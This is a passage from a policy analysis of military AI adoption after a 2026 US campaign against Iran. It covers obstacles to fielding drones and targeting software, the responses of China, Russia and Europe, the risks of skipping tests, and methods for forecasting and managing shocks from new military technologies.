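He said this before the Pentagon's 2027 request, in which AI and joint command systems account for about 4 per cent of the $1.5 trillion total, or about 1 per cent without the computing centres. The total was 42 per cent larger than the 2026 budget, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026), and DefenseScoop reports that $350 billion of it was to come through reconciliation. The Senate Appropriations Committee moved less than $69 billion of that one-time money into its regular bill, which totals nearly $1.1 trillion. By late November,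 Beinart was reporting that the final figure would probably be closer to $1 trillion, roughly what Congress had provided for 2026. So far, this spending fits Scharre's description better than it fits a race.

Grossman and Goldman reach a similar view by a different argument. They call the rush to deploy AI "the wrong race" because a good enough model that works inside a real operation is worth more than the newest model that doesn't. They say projects commonly fail because the data are poor, nobody connects the model to the systems people use, or the training is inadequate. These problems are worse in armed forces, where the computing, modelling and operational staff usually belong to separate organisations.

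The most detailed account of what slows adoption is *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study by Jake Steckler, a former Army aviation officer. He interviewed officials, manufacturers and people who had worked in Ukraine. Using autonomous drones as his main case, he sorted the obstacles into eight groups and asked which of them a major war against an equal opponent would remove.

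| Obstacle | Example | Effect of a major war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Software that recognises objects performs about 30 per cent worse on a drone's small computer than in the laboratory | More money and talent would help, but not with the hardest problems |
| Military culture | The Army kept pairing Apache helicopters with an unsuitable drone for about a decade | Would give way after early setbacks |
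| Bureaucracy | Two offices split responsibility for one small attack drone, one taking the aircraft and the other its warhead | Would ease quickly |
| Politics | Congress repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring the Global Hawk | Would ease first |
| Industry | A builder of unmanned ships competes with AI data centres for the same engines | Shortages of parts and high labour costs would persist |
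| Testing | An unmanned Navy helicopter flew a year after its contract but was not cleared for operations for another six | Tests would be shorter, with some minimum standard |
| Integration into units | A warship's captain put off an AI software update during fighting in 2024 | Would remain difficult |
| Human oversight | Permission to fire took up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s | Commanders would probably keep the authority |

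The Apache case is another combat success that led to little. In Iraq in 2006 an Army task force paired Apaches with drones, and its commander said the share of successful missions rose from 80 per cent to as much as 95 per cent. From 2014 the Army tried to make the pairing permanent with the Shadow, an older drone that took a long time to launch and couldn't fly in wind and rain that Apaches could handle. It also gave busy helicopter crews more to do. Some units left their Shadows at home when they went to war. The Army was still publishing papers praising the pairing in 2024, months after announcing the programme's end. Steckler has first-hand knowledge of the pairing. The Army named his squadron its best aviation battalion in 2021, partly for its commitment to the idea.

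The ship's captain had a different reason for delaying installation of the AI system during the fighting with Yemen's Houthi movement, which was uncertainty about using it in combat. The Navy had bought the software, and a budget analyst would have counted that as progress, but without training or doctrine the people in danger didn't trust it.

According to Steckler, these obstacles remain significant in peacetime and even in a limited war, so a demonstration in another country's war should remove even fewer of them. It could ease the political obstacles and perhaps some of the bureaucratic ones, since legislators and senior officials watch the news, but it can't train crews or build battery factories. The Senate Appropriations Committee complained of the "slow and incomplete application of lessons from modern battlefields" in American training and doctrine, even though American forces had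 been fighting on one of those battlefields.

Steckler acknowledges, though, that drones are a hard case. The Iran campaign mainly demonstrated decision-support software, which needs no motors or batteries and which regional commands were already using. Even among drones, the LUCAS went from a $30 million contract to combat in less than a year. The obstacles are therefore better evidence against a sudden race in autonomous weapons than against one in targeting software.

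These obstacles also slow adoption more than spending. A government that fears its rival will pay for AI whether or not its own units can use it, and the rival will see the budget but not a captain's decision to postpone an update. If American officials believe, as Ruzic does, that China has fewer such obstacles, knowing about their own will make them more nervous. Ruzic acknowledges that he infers this about China from outward signs, because its institutions are opaque to foreigners.

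### What other countries have done since February

China soon responded publicly. On 23 April the *PLA Daily* said the war was the first in which AI was used throughout the cycle of operations, from analysing intelligence to assessing damage. According to Liu's *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military*, the newspaper said AI-driven warfare was at a "turning point" and urged the PLA to adopt the technology faster.

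Chinese military researchers were more careful. Tye Graham, a retired US Army officer who studies China, surveyed their work in Breaking Defense's *What China's PLA says it is learning from the Iran war* (2026). Kuang Lasheng, of the PLA's Academy of Military Science, attributed the American campaign's speed to years of human intelligence, tracking and rehearsal before the war, which had given the software good data. Others warned that old or deceptive data would undermine AI targeting. Scholars at the National University of Defense Technology wrote about Maven. Much of this work continued research from before 2026, and Graham found that the war had reinforced China's existing plans. He cautioned that the articles do not prove any change in Chinese doctrine or purchases.

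Some of the Chinese writing points to countering AI instead of matching it. Two researchers at the National Defense University argued in April that data centres, ports and pipelines were now important targets. Others stressed Iran's use of cheap drones to exhaust expensive interceptors. Smith notes that the two sides in an arms race need not build the same weapon, as when castle builders competed with the makers of siege equipment. If China responds to American targeting software with decoys, false data and missiles aimed at computing centres, a comparison of the two countries' AI budgets will not show that response.

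AI was also only one of the lessons Chinese observers drew from the war. The Cipher Brief reported that early lessons posted by the Chinese military warned against "blind faith in peace" and stressed superior firepower. *150 Days of Iran War* (2026), from the Singapore research school RSIS, reported that by July Chinese analysts believed the war had exposed weaknesses in American leadership, forces and alliances. The campaign had struck 13,000 targets without ending the war. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reported that in late November Iran was still attacking American forces and had effectively blockaded the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Rivals who draw the same conclusion will be less alarmed by the campaign's speed.

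China also has reasons of its own to want military AI. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles by keyword. Articles about AI rose from 967 in 2018 to 2,513 in 2025, and those insisting that human commanders have the final say over AI rose from 45 to 153. Both increases came before the Iran campaign. The counts reflect what the military's leaders were willing to publish, which may differ from what officers think. In January 2026 China's defence ministry announced investigations of two more members of the commission that runs the armed forces, leaving only President Xi Jinping and an officer who has never commanded troops in the field. Lim argues that Xi distrusts his commanders and hopes machines will make up for their shortcomings. If that is right, some of China's spending on military AI would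 continue even if the United States stopped its own, and that spending would be wrongly counted as a reaction in Richardson's equations.

There is less evidence of new Chinese equipment. *China touts AI ‘brain’ to speed up satellite targeting* (Kong, 2026) reports that in May Chinese researchers presented an AI system that they say automates satellite targeting and works around problems without human help. They probably began the work before February. According to *China’s Surging AI-Fueled ‘Kill Web’ Battle Networks* (Trevithick, 2026), Senator Mike Rounds told a defence forum in December that over the past year China had added AI to its targeting networks much faster than Americans had imagined. Rounds sits on the committees that see classified intelligence, but he gave no figures, and part of that year came before the war.

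History suggests that any large Chinese change would take years. *Chinese Lessons from the US-Israel-Iran War in 2026* (Kumar, 2026) traces the PLA's reorganisation of its regional commands in 2015 and 2016 to lessons from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. China announces its defence budget each March, so officials must have prepared the 2026 figure before the bombing began, and the first budget that the campaign could have shaped will appear in March 2027. Even then, China publishes no separate figure for AI spending.

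Russia has had its own war in Ukraine to learn from. Its 2026 budget, adopted three months before the campaign, allocated slightly less to defence than in 2025. Ruzic describes how the Lancet's manufacturer kept upgrading the drone through early 2026 in response to operators in Ukraine, adding better antennas, larger warheads and clearer video. He also cites a Russian claim that the drone hit 77.7 per cent of its targets by mid-2024, but this figure warrants caution because the drone films its own hits. No known Russian decision cites the Iran campaign.

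European governments had also made their main commitments before the campaign. In June 2025 NATO members agreed to raise spending on defence and related security to 5 per cent of national income by 2035. NATO bought its own version of Maven in the spring of 2025, almost a year before the bombing of Iran, so American allies did not need the campaign to persuade them. They have learned more from Ukraine about how to buy equipment. Ukraine has invited Western manufacturers to test equipment in combat since July 2025, and German companies send software updates directly to the front. Luke Pollard, a British defence minister, called Ukraine "a laboratory for war" and wants to cut the time Britain takes to buy equipment from six years to two.

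### The cost of hurrying

A race could do harm without causing a war, by leading each side to use untested systems. Smith mentions the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players who each do what is best for themselves both end up worse off than if they had cooperated, as another common model of arms races. It also applies to testing. Suppose, with invented values, that a side that fields AI first gains 2 points and its rival loses 2, and that a side that skips tests loses 1 point to accidents. If only one side skips tests, it gains 1 and the other loses 2. If both skip them, neither gets ahead and each loses 1. Each side does better by skipping tests whatever the other does, so both skip, though both would be better off if both tested.

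The result depends on an untested system bringing an advantage. If being first is worth only half a point, a side that skips tests always does worse. Steckler's evidence suggests that the advantage is often that small. The Pentagon chose the Switchblade attack drone for Replicator quickly, but limited early testing had left it unprepared for the jamming in Ukraine. In the Second World War, the United States rushed the B-29 bomber into production and lost more of them to engine trouble than to enemy fire. Equipment that fails wastes the head start, and soldiers who have seen it fail stop using it.

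Cheap drones are an exception. A Ukrainian soldier told Steckler that when a new model went wrong, "we simply stop using it". That works because the operator sees the drone miss. An error in a list of targets is much harder to notice, because a bomb can land where the software proposed and still hit the wrong building. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* stresses that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation. They can learn this only if someone has measured when the machine tends to be wrong.

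In May 2025 the Pentagon weakened its ability to test new systems by ordering cuts of nearly 74 per cent in the staff of its testing office and 80 per cent in the office's budget. Like the 30-day rule for new models, the cuts came before the Iran campaign, so the pressure to hurry arose without a demonstration. A campaign that officials describe as a success could still make the cuts harder to reverse.

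Speed is most dangerous where a mistake could start or widen a war. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a computer system called VRYAN to estimate the likelihood of an American surprise attack from signs such as stocks in blood banks. Scharre recounts that intelligence officers, whose superiors judged them on how much they reported, fed it worthless data. Nobody could check its estimates against real surprise attacks, and an AI system doing the same job would have this problem too. He also fears a "flash war", in which automated forces escalate against each other faster than people can follow. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices move too violently, but no equivalent body could halt two armies. Scharre also sees a stabilising effect, because better surveillance makes it harder to gather an army in secret, as it did for Russia before its invasion of Ukraine.

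The same fear of falling behind is an objection to the proposals made in 2026 to slow the development of the most advanced AI. According to a commentary from Australia's Lowy Institute, states will keep racing towards artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most tasks, even if they think a catastrophe is likely, because they see certain defeat as worse. A campaign that seemed to prove AI's value in war would strengthen this objection, but there is no evidence that the Iran campaign has affected the outcome of any of the proposals.

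The commentary's argument assumes a winner-take-all contest. Targeting software does not fit that assumption if Grossman and Goldman are right that a good enough model, well used, beats the newest one. In that case, a pause in frontier development would hurt armed forces less than its opponents suggest and do little to slow the military use of AI, because armed forces have years of work to do with the models they already own.

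## How could the next such shock be anticipated?

Forecasters have often named the right technology years before a war made it famous. They have been much worse at predicting when it would matter, who would use it first and how fast others would follow. Before 2022 many people warned about cheap drones, but few armed forces acted on the warnings. To prepare, a government therefore needs some arrangements that will help even if its forecasters pick the wrong weapon.

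### Two forecasts of precise weapons

In May 1984 Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff, wrote in *Red Star*, the Soviet armed forces' newspaper, that new non-nuclear weapons would raise the destructive power of conventional forces "by at least an order of magnitude" (tenfold). He thought this would make their effects close to those of weapons of mass destruction. According to *The Evolution of Precision Strike* (Watts, 2013), the remark reflected Soviet writers' expectation that armies would combine guided weapons, wide-area sensors and automated command into a "reconnaissance-strike complex" that could find a target and hit it almost at once. These writers put the chance that a single weapon would destroy its target at 0.6 to 0.9, even if the target could move.

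No battle had yet shown this. The Soviet writers were reacting to American research, such as the Assault Breaker programme, which tested missiles that would scatter small guided weapons over tanks far behind the front. Ogarkov was also campaigning for a change of policy, and FitzGerald (1986), in *Marshal Ogarkov on Modern War*, found that his writings from 1977 to 1985 pressed the Soviet forces increasingly hard to change how they fought. The leadership moved him to other duties in September 1984, and he repeated his case in a book the following year.

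The Gulf War bore out part of his forecast. A Pentagon advisory board estimated afterwards that a ton of guided bombs was as effective as 12 to 20 tons of unguided ones. *The Likely Future Course of the Revolution in Military Affairs* (2010), by the Washington defence research institute CSBA, reports that 8 per cent of the munitions American aircraft used in that campaign were guided, compared with about 65 per cent in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. But armed forces learned to hit fixed targets reliably long before they could hit moving ones. In 1991 aircrews destroyed almost none of Iraq's mobile Scud launchers, even when they had just seen a missile launched.

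The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which compares American and foreign military strength over the long term, had followed the Soviet writers since the 1970s. In December 1990 its director, Andrew Marshall, asked Andrew Krepinevich, an officer on his staff, to think about how warfare might change. The formal study ran from August 1991 to July 1992, so Krepinevich was forecasting what would follow the Gulf War, not the war itself. The published version, *The Military-Technical Revolution* (Krepinevich, 2002), likened the war to the battle of Cambrai in 1917, where a mass of British tanks broke through the German lines but could not hold the ground. Krepinevich thought the war had given only a glimpse of the new way of fighting, and that the rest might take another decade or two because armed forces still had to work out the organisation and tactics. He also expected rivals to respond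 with decoys, tunnels, jamming and nuclear weapons.

Krepinevich's caution about timing has held up well. Many American observers assumed that other countries would soon catch up, but Watts found in 2013 that the United States still had a near monopoly on long-range precision strike. He argued that few other states needed to strike moving targets far from home, and that the networks for doing so had proved extraordinarily hard to build and keep working in combat. Watts had served in Marshall's office and later worked at the institute that Krepinevich ran, so he had no obvious motive to dwell on this mistaken assumption. The slow spread also fits Horowitz's prediction for innovations that require a lot of organisational change.

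A second version of the study, in July 1993, forecast that small and irregular wars would remain the most common kind. It described a possible "street fighter" enemy that would accept heavy losses, fight in difficult terrain and attack civilians. This description fit several enemies the United States later faced fairly well. According to Watts, though, the Pentagon's war games in the 1990s mostly featured an equal opponent with its own long-range weapons.

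### How accurate are such forecasts?

In 2000, Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution predicted how far 29 kinds of military technology would advance by 2020. In *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020* (2018), he concluded that events had generally supported his caution, and he left 19 of the 29 forecasts unchanged. But he revised all eight forecasts of "high" change. Seven of those technologies, including chemical sensors, advanced only moderately, while robotics advanced far more than he had expected.

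By O'Hanlon's own grades, 24 of the 29 technologies advanced moderately. A forecaster who had predicted moderate progress for all 29 would have got five more right than he did, but would have missed drones. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster can spot the few changes that matter. O'Hanlon blames his mistake about robotics partly on judging technologies one at a time, when the change came from combining them. He also thinks that the wars after 2001 gave American forces urgent reasons to adopt drones, which no study of engineering trends could have predicted.

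Kott and Perconti (2018), both then at the US Army Research Laboratory, ran a broader test in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They collected 81 forecasts for 2020 from five sources published in the 1990s, including a novel, and asked ten Army scientists to score each from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about sensors, computing and communications averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65.

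Kott and Perconti cite an earlier study which found that only 14 per cent of technology forecasts made more than ten years ahead succeeded. Much of the difference between that figure and their own average probably comes from what each study counted as success. The earlier researchers required the event to happen near the predicted date, so a forecast made 20 years ahead was right only if the event came between years 14 and 26. Kott and Perconti asked only whether a working system existed somewhere in the world by 2020. They deliberately ignored whether any army had adopted it, because that depends on whether a war breaks out, and they recommend forecasting technology and war separately. They also did not count technologies that arrived without anyone predicting them, so their average does not measure how often forecasters are surprised.

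### The warnings about cheap drones

In *The Future of Warfare*, published eight years before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the retired American Marine officer T. X. Hammes (2014) contrasted weapons that are "small, many, smart" with the few, very expensive ones that the Pentagon preferred. Scharre (2015) told the Senate Armed Services Committee that many changes in warfare would come from the spread of existing technologies. In July 2016 a US Army manual described drones as the "most challenging and prevalent threat platform" its forces faced, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reported. That summer the Army also used shop-bought drones in mock attacks on convoys.

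The National Academies' *Counter-Unmanned Aircraft System (CUAS) Capability for Battalion-and-Below Operations* (2018) predicted that enemies would use coordinated groups of tens to hundreds of small drones by 2025, much earlier than the Army expected. The Army's three planning periods ended in 2025, 2035 and 2050. The study committee wanted to replace them with periods ending in 2019, 2022 and 2025 because it thought nobody could reliably predict what small drones would do more than eight years ahead.

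By then there was also evidence from combat. According to NDU Press (2020), the US National Defense University's publisher, Islamic State drones had contested the airspace below 3,500 feet in parts of Syria, and American ground forces were generally unable to stop such attacks. In February 2021 General Kenneth McKenzie, who ran American operations in the Middle East, called small drones the most worrying tactical development since the roadside bombs of Iraq. Army Times' *Drones are biggest tactical concern since IEDs rose in Iraq* (2021) quotes him saying that anyone could buy one for $1,000. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *U.S. Forces Operating ‘Without Complete Air Superiority’ Due to Small, Armed Drones*, he told Congress in April 2021 that his forces were operating "without complete air superiority" for the first time since the Korean War.

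These people were right about the danger and the price. But most of them were thinking of militants attacking American troops, and none of them described two large armies using up millions of drones a year. The committee's forecast of coordinated groups of drones was probably too early. *Evolution Not Revolution* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, found that people still piloted most of the drones in Ukraine and that the drones were not broadly networked. According to the Atlantic Council's *Small, smart, many and cheaper*, Hammes said that the general trend had held but that he was surprised by how quickly users adapted. His example was Ukrainian carpenters who built wooden drones with outboard motors and a range of 750 kilometres.

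Such warnings are easy to overrate in hindsight. Small Wars Journal's *A 2016 Warning About Weaponized Drones* (March 2026) revisited the Army's convoy experiment because small drones had since become so important. Editors seldom revive warnings that proved wrong, so nobody knows how many equally confident ones there were.

The US military had difficulty acting on the warnings. According to the National Academies, the Army had withdrawn the air-defence units from its combat brigades in the early 2000s, after deciding that the end of the Soviet Union had removed any serious threat from the air. An Army team that later worked on defences against small drones found that hobby drones improved faster than the Army could equip its troops, and that policy rules caused further delay, according to an article in Small Wars Journal. The Pentagon did not add protection against small drones to its Replicator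 programme until 2024.

### Five signs to watch

The cases in earlier sections suggest five signs that a technology is ready for a wartime demonstration to change its prospects:

- The system works, but few units are in the field. Buyers can then act on a success by placing orders, without waiting years for development.
- A stalled programme has a committed backer, who can use a success to reopen the argument about money.
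- A war is likely whose conditions suit the technology. Without one, it may never get the chance to impress anybody.
- A civilian industry can supply it quickly, before attention moves elsewhere.
- It has had small successes that drew little notice. These are evidence that it works, and most of the audience has yet to react to them.

The table applies them to three dates, using only what people could have known at the time.

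| Sign | August 1990: GPS receivers | August 2001: Predator | December 2021: small drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works, but few in the field | Yes. Tests had proved it, and most troops had no receiver | Yes. It had fired a missile, and the fleet was small | Yes. Militants and Ukrainian units used them, and most armies had few |
| Stalled programme with a backer | No. GPS already had its money | Partly. General Jumper backed arming it, and work was under way | No. Its advocates were mostly soldiers and volunteers |
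| Suitable war | Yes. Troops were deploying to a desert | No | Partly. Russian troops were gathering near Ukraine, but few people expected a long war |
| Civilian industry | Yes. Surveyors already bought receivers | No | Yes. Hobbyists bought millions of drones |
| Small successes, little noticed | In surveying, not in battle | Partly. Congress had noticed Bosnia | Yes. Islamic State in Syria, and Ukraine since 2015 |

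None of the three showed all five signs. In 1990, a forecaster looking for a stalled programme with a powerful backer would have chosen missile defence, which President Bush wanted and Congress doubted. Missile defence did receive a record sum the next year. In 2021, many forecasters would have chosen the TB2, which was much better known than the quadcopter.

These three dates are a biased sample, because a large purchase followed each of them. The American reconnaissance drones of 1975 are a useful check. They worked but were few, had committed backers and had won little-noticed successes, yet the Air Force dropped them. They lacked a suitable war and a civilian industry. The Predator succeeded without a civilian industry, so a suitable war looks more important. It is also the sign that appears with the least warning. American planners had more than five months between Iraq's invasion of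 Kuwait and the first air strikes, but only 26 days between the attacks of 11 September and the first strikes on Afghanistan.

As of late 2026, software that lets groups of drones coordinate their attacks fits the signs. The Pentagon has requested money for it, which Congress has not yet provided. Commercial companies write much of the code, and armies are already fighting with huge numbers of drones. The main doubt is whether the software works well enough against heavy jamming.

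### Methods of forecasting

Isaacson and colleagues turned their case studies into a procedure that intelligence analysts can use to look for warning signs of military innovation. The analyst first asks whether a state has a strong reason to innovate, and then whether its society is cohesive enough to supply what the change requires. Next, the analyst looks inside the armed forces for "product champions", senior officers who argue for new ways of fighting, and for career paths open to reformers. A recent defeat may also help innovation. Finally, the analyst studies the state's strategy through its doctrine, equipment and exercises, because analysts otherwise tend to assume that an opponent will do what they expect or hope.

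Ukraine in 2021 would have looked like a strong candidate because it faced a much richer enemy and had lost territory in 2014. But these indicators identify only who might innovate, not when.

**War games.** In 2002 the American military's Millennium Challenge exercise pitted its forces against an enemy with the weapons that Iran was expected to have by 2007. Paul Van Riper, the retired Marine general who commanded the enemy side, opened with a surprise attack and sank 16 American ships, as CSBA recounts. The organisers put the ships back into play and restricted what he could do, and he complained that the rest of the exercise was scripted. His attack looks prescient now that Iran has effectively blockaded the Strait of Hormuz, in 2026.

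Air Force Times' *These wargames explored drone attacks on US military bases* reported that American officials held such a game in March 2025, three months before Ukraine's drones struck Russian bombers at their bases. Wargames are good at making officials consider scenarios they would dismiss on paper. They cannot show how likely a scenario is, because the organisers choose it, and they help only if the organisers accept unwelcome results.

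A reference class is a group of similar past cases whose results give a forecaster a starting estimate. The forecast studies above can serve as one. A forecaster asked whether a predicted sensor will exist in 20 years could start near Kott and Perconti's 0.87, but one asked to name the year should start much closer to the earlier study's 0.14. Wartime demonstrations have no proper reference class yet, because nobody has assembled a sample that includes the forgotten successes.

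**Probability forecasts.** A probability forecast attaches a number to a question that will have a clear answer by a stated date. Breaking a question into steps makes it easier to see where two forecasters disagree. The numbers here are invented. Suppose that a forecaster wants the probability that a new military technology will set off a rise in a rival's funding, and estimates:

- 0.6 that a war suited to the technology begins within two years
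- 0.3 that, if it does, one side publicly credits a success to the technology
- 0.4 that, if that happens too, a rival's funding rises and the rise can be traced to the success

The probability of all three is 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.072, or about 7 per cent. Multiplying the estimates is valid only because each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

| What has happened so far | Probability of the whole chain |
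|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 per cent |
| The war has begun | 12 per cent |
| One side has publicly credited a success | 40 per cent |

On these figures, the outbreak of war should change the forecast only modestly, and the publicised success should change it a great deal. The last step, tracing the money, is the hardest to judge. If the true figure for that step is 0.2, lower than the forecaster assumed, the starting probability falls to under 4 per cent.

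A shock can be fairly likely overall even if each technology has only a 7 per cent chance of causing one. Suppose ten technologies have the same chances, the same war suits them all, and their outcomes are independent once it begins. The probability that at least one sets off a rise in funding is 0.6 × (1 − 0.88¹⁰), or about 43 per cent. So a government may have good reason to expect some shock while having little idea which technology will cause it.

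Nobody can tell from one event whether 7 per cent was a good estimate. The usual measure of forecasts is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.07 scores about 0.005 if nothing happens and about 0.86 if the event occurs, so only the average over many forecasts is informative. Wars that fit a given technology are rare, so it makes sense to also score forecasts of the separate steps, such as whether a government will publish its hit rates or raise next year's budget request, because these are settled sooner and more often.

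### What can be arranged beforehand

In his foreword to Krepinevich's study, Marshall listed ways for the Pentagon to benefit from a change in warfare, including setting up experimental units, protecting the careers of innovative officers, buying new equipment in small numbers for trials, and deciding what allies would do. These measures would help a state adopt a new weapon, while other arrangements could keep it from overreacting to someone else's new weapon.

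Governments would have to set up an independent review of combat claims before the fighting, because reviewers who start after a war may find that nobody kept the data, as happened with the Patriot missile. A legislature could name the reviewers in advance, set a date for their first report and require units to record each firing. A reported success would then be much better evidence that a system works, because a useless system would be less likely to be credited with one.

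Commanders will object that recorders and paperwork burden troops in combat, and that the enemy could use published hit rates to decide where to attack. Legislators could receive the detailed figures in secret, but the public would see only the official claims. Delay is a more serious problem. GAO reported its findings on the Patriot after Congress had approved the funding. An early report with a wide range of error would probably be more useful than a precise one after the vote.

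Legislators could also release money in stages. Suppose, using invented costs, that a programme needs $10 billion and, as in the earlier illustration about a legislator, has a 0.36 chance of working after a publicised success. If the legislature commits everything at once, the expected waste is 0.64 × $10 billion, or $6.4 billion. If it releases $2 billion first and the rest only if the programme passes a reliable test, the expected waste is about $1.3 billion.

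Staged funding delays a system that does work, which could lead to more deaths in a war. Manufacturers are also reluctant to build factories on the promise of a first instalment, as the Senate Appropriations Committee argued about drones. Staging is therefore better suited to an expensive system still in development, such as a missile defence, than to ammunition that an army uses up every day. For cheap equipment that already exists, a small trial purchase serves much the same purpose, as the Pentagon's early orders of civilian GPS receivers did.

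States could agree on limits on a weapon's use, for example that a person must approve each strike, before it wins a battle and its owner has more to give up. Such agreements have a mixed record. In a 1930 naval treaty, the United States agreed that a submarine must put a merchant ship's crew in safety before sinking the ship. Within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor, it ordered its submarines to sink Japanese ships without restriction. The main powers in Europe did not use poison gas against each other's armies in the Second World War, but fear of retaliation probably restrained them more than the 1925 treaty that banned it.

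Rules written early can also restrict weapons that their negotiators did not have in mind, as when the 1987 treaty on ground-launched missiles seemed for a time to forbid arming the Predator drone. Rules on software are hard to verify, because an outsider cannot see whether a person really approved a strike. A limit that a government adopts for its own forces does not require checking a rival, but the government can drop it as easily as it adopted it.

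The last arrangement is regular contact between rivals. In 1972 the American and Soviet navies agreed on rules for encounters at sea between their ships and aircraft, and their officers then met yearly to review complaints. Similar meetings about AI or drones could let each side ask what a much-publicised system had actually done. In Richardson's model, correcting an exaggerated belief about a rival would slow the build-up.

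However, the owner of a new weapon may want its rival to overestimate it, because that helps deter an attack, and the rival has good reason to distrust what it hears. Contact is also easy to suspend when it is most needed. China broke off several military talks with the United States in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House visited Taiwan, and did not fully resume them until more than a year later. Narrow, technical contacts may last longer. The naval meetings continued through most of the tension of the 1980s, perhaps because neither navy wanted a collision and each could see whether the other was following the rules.
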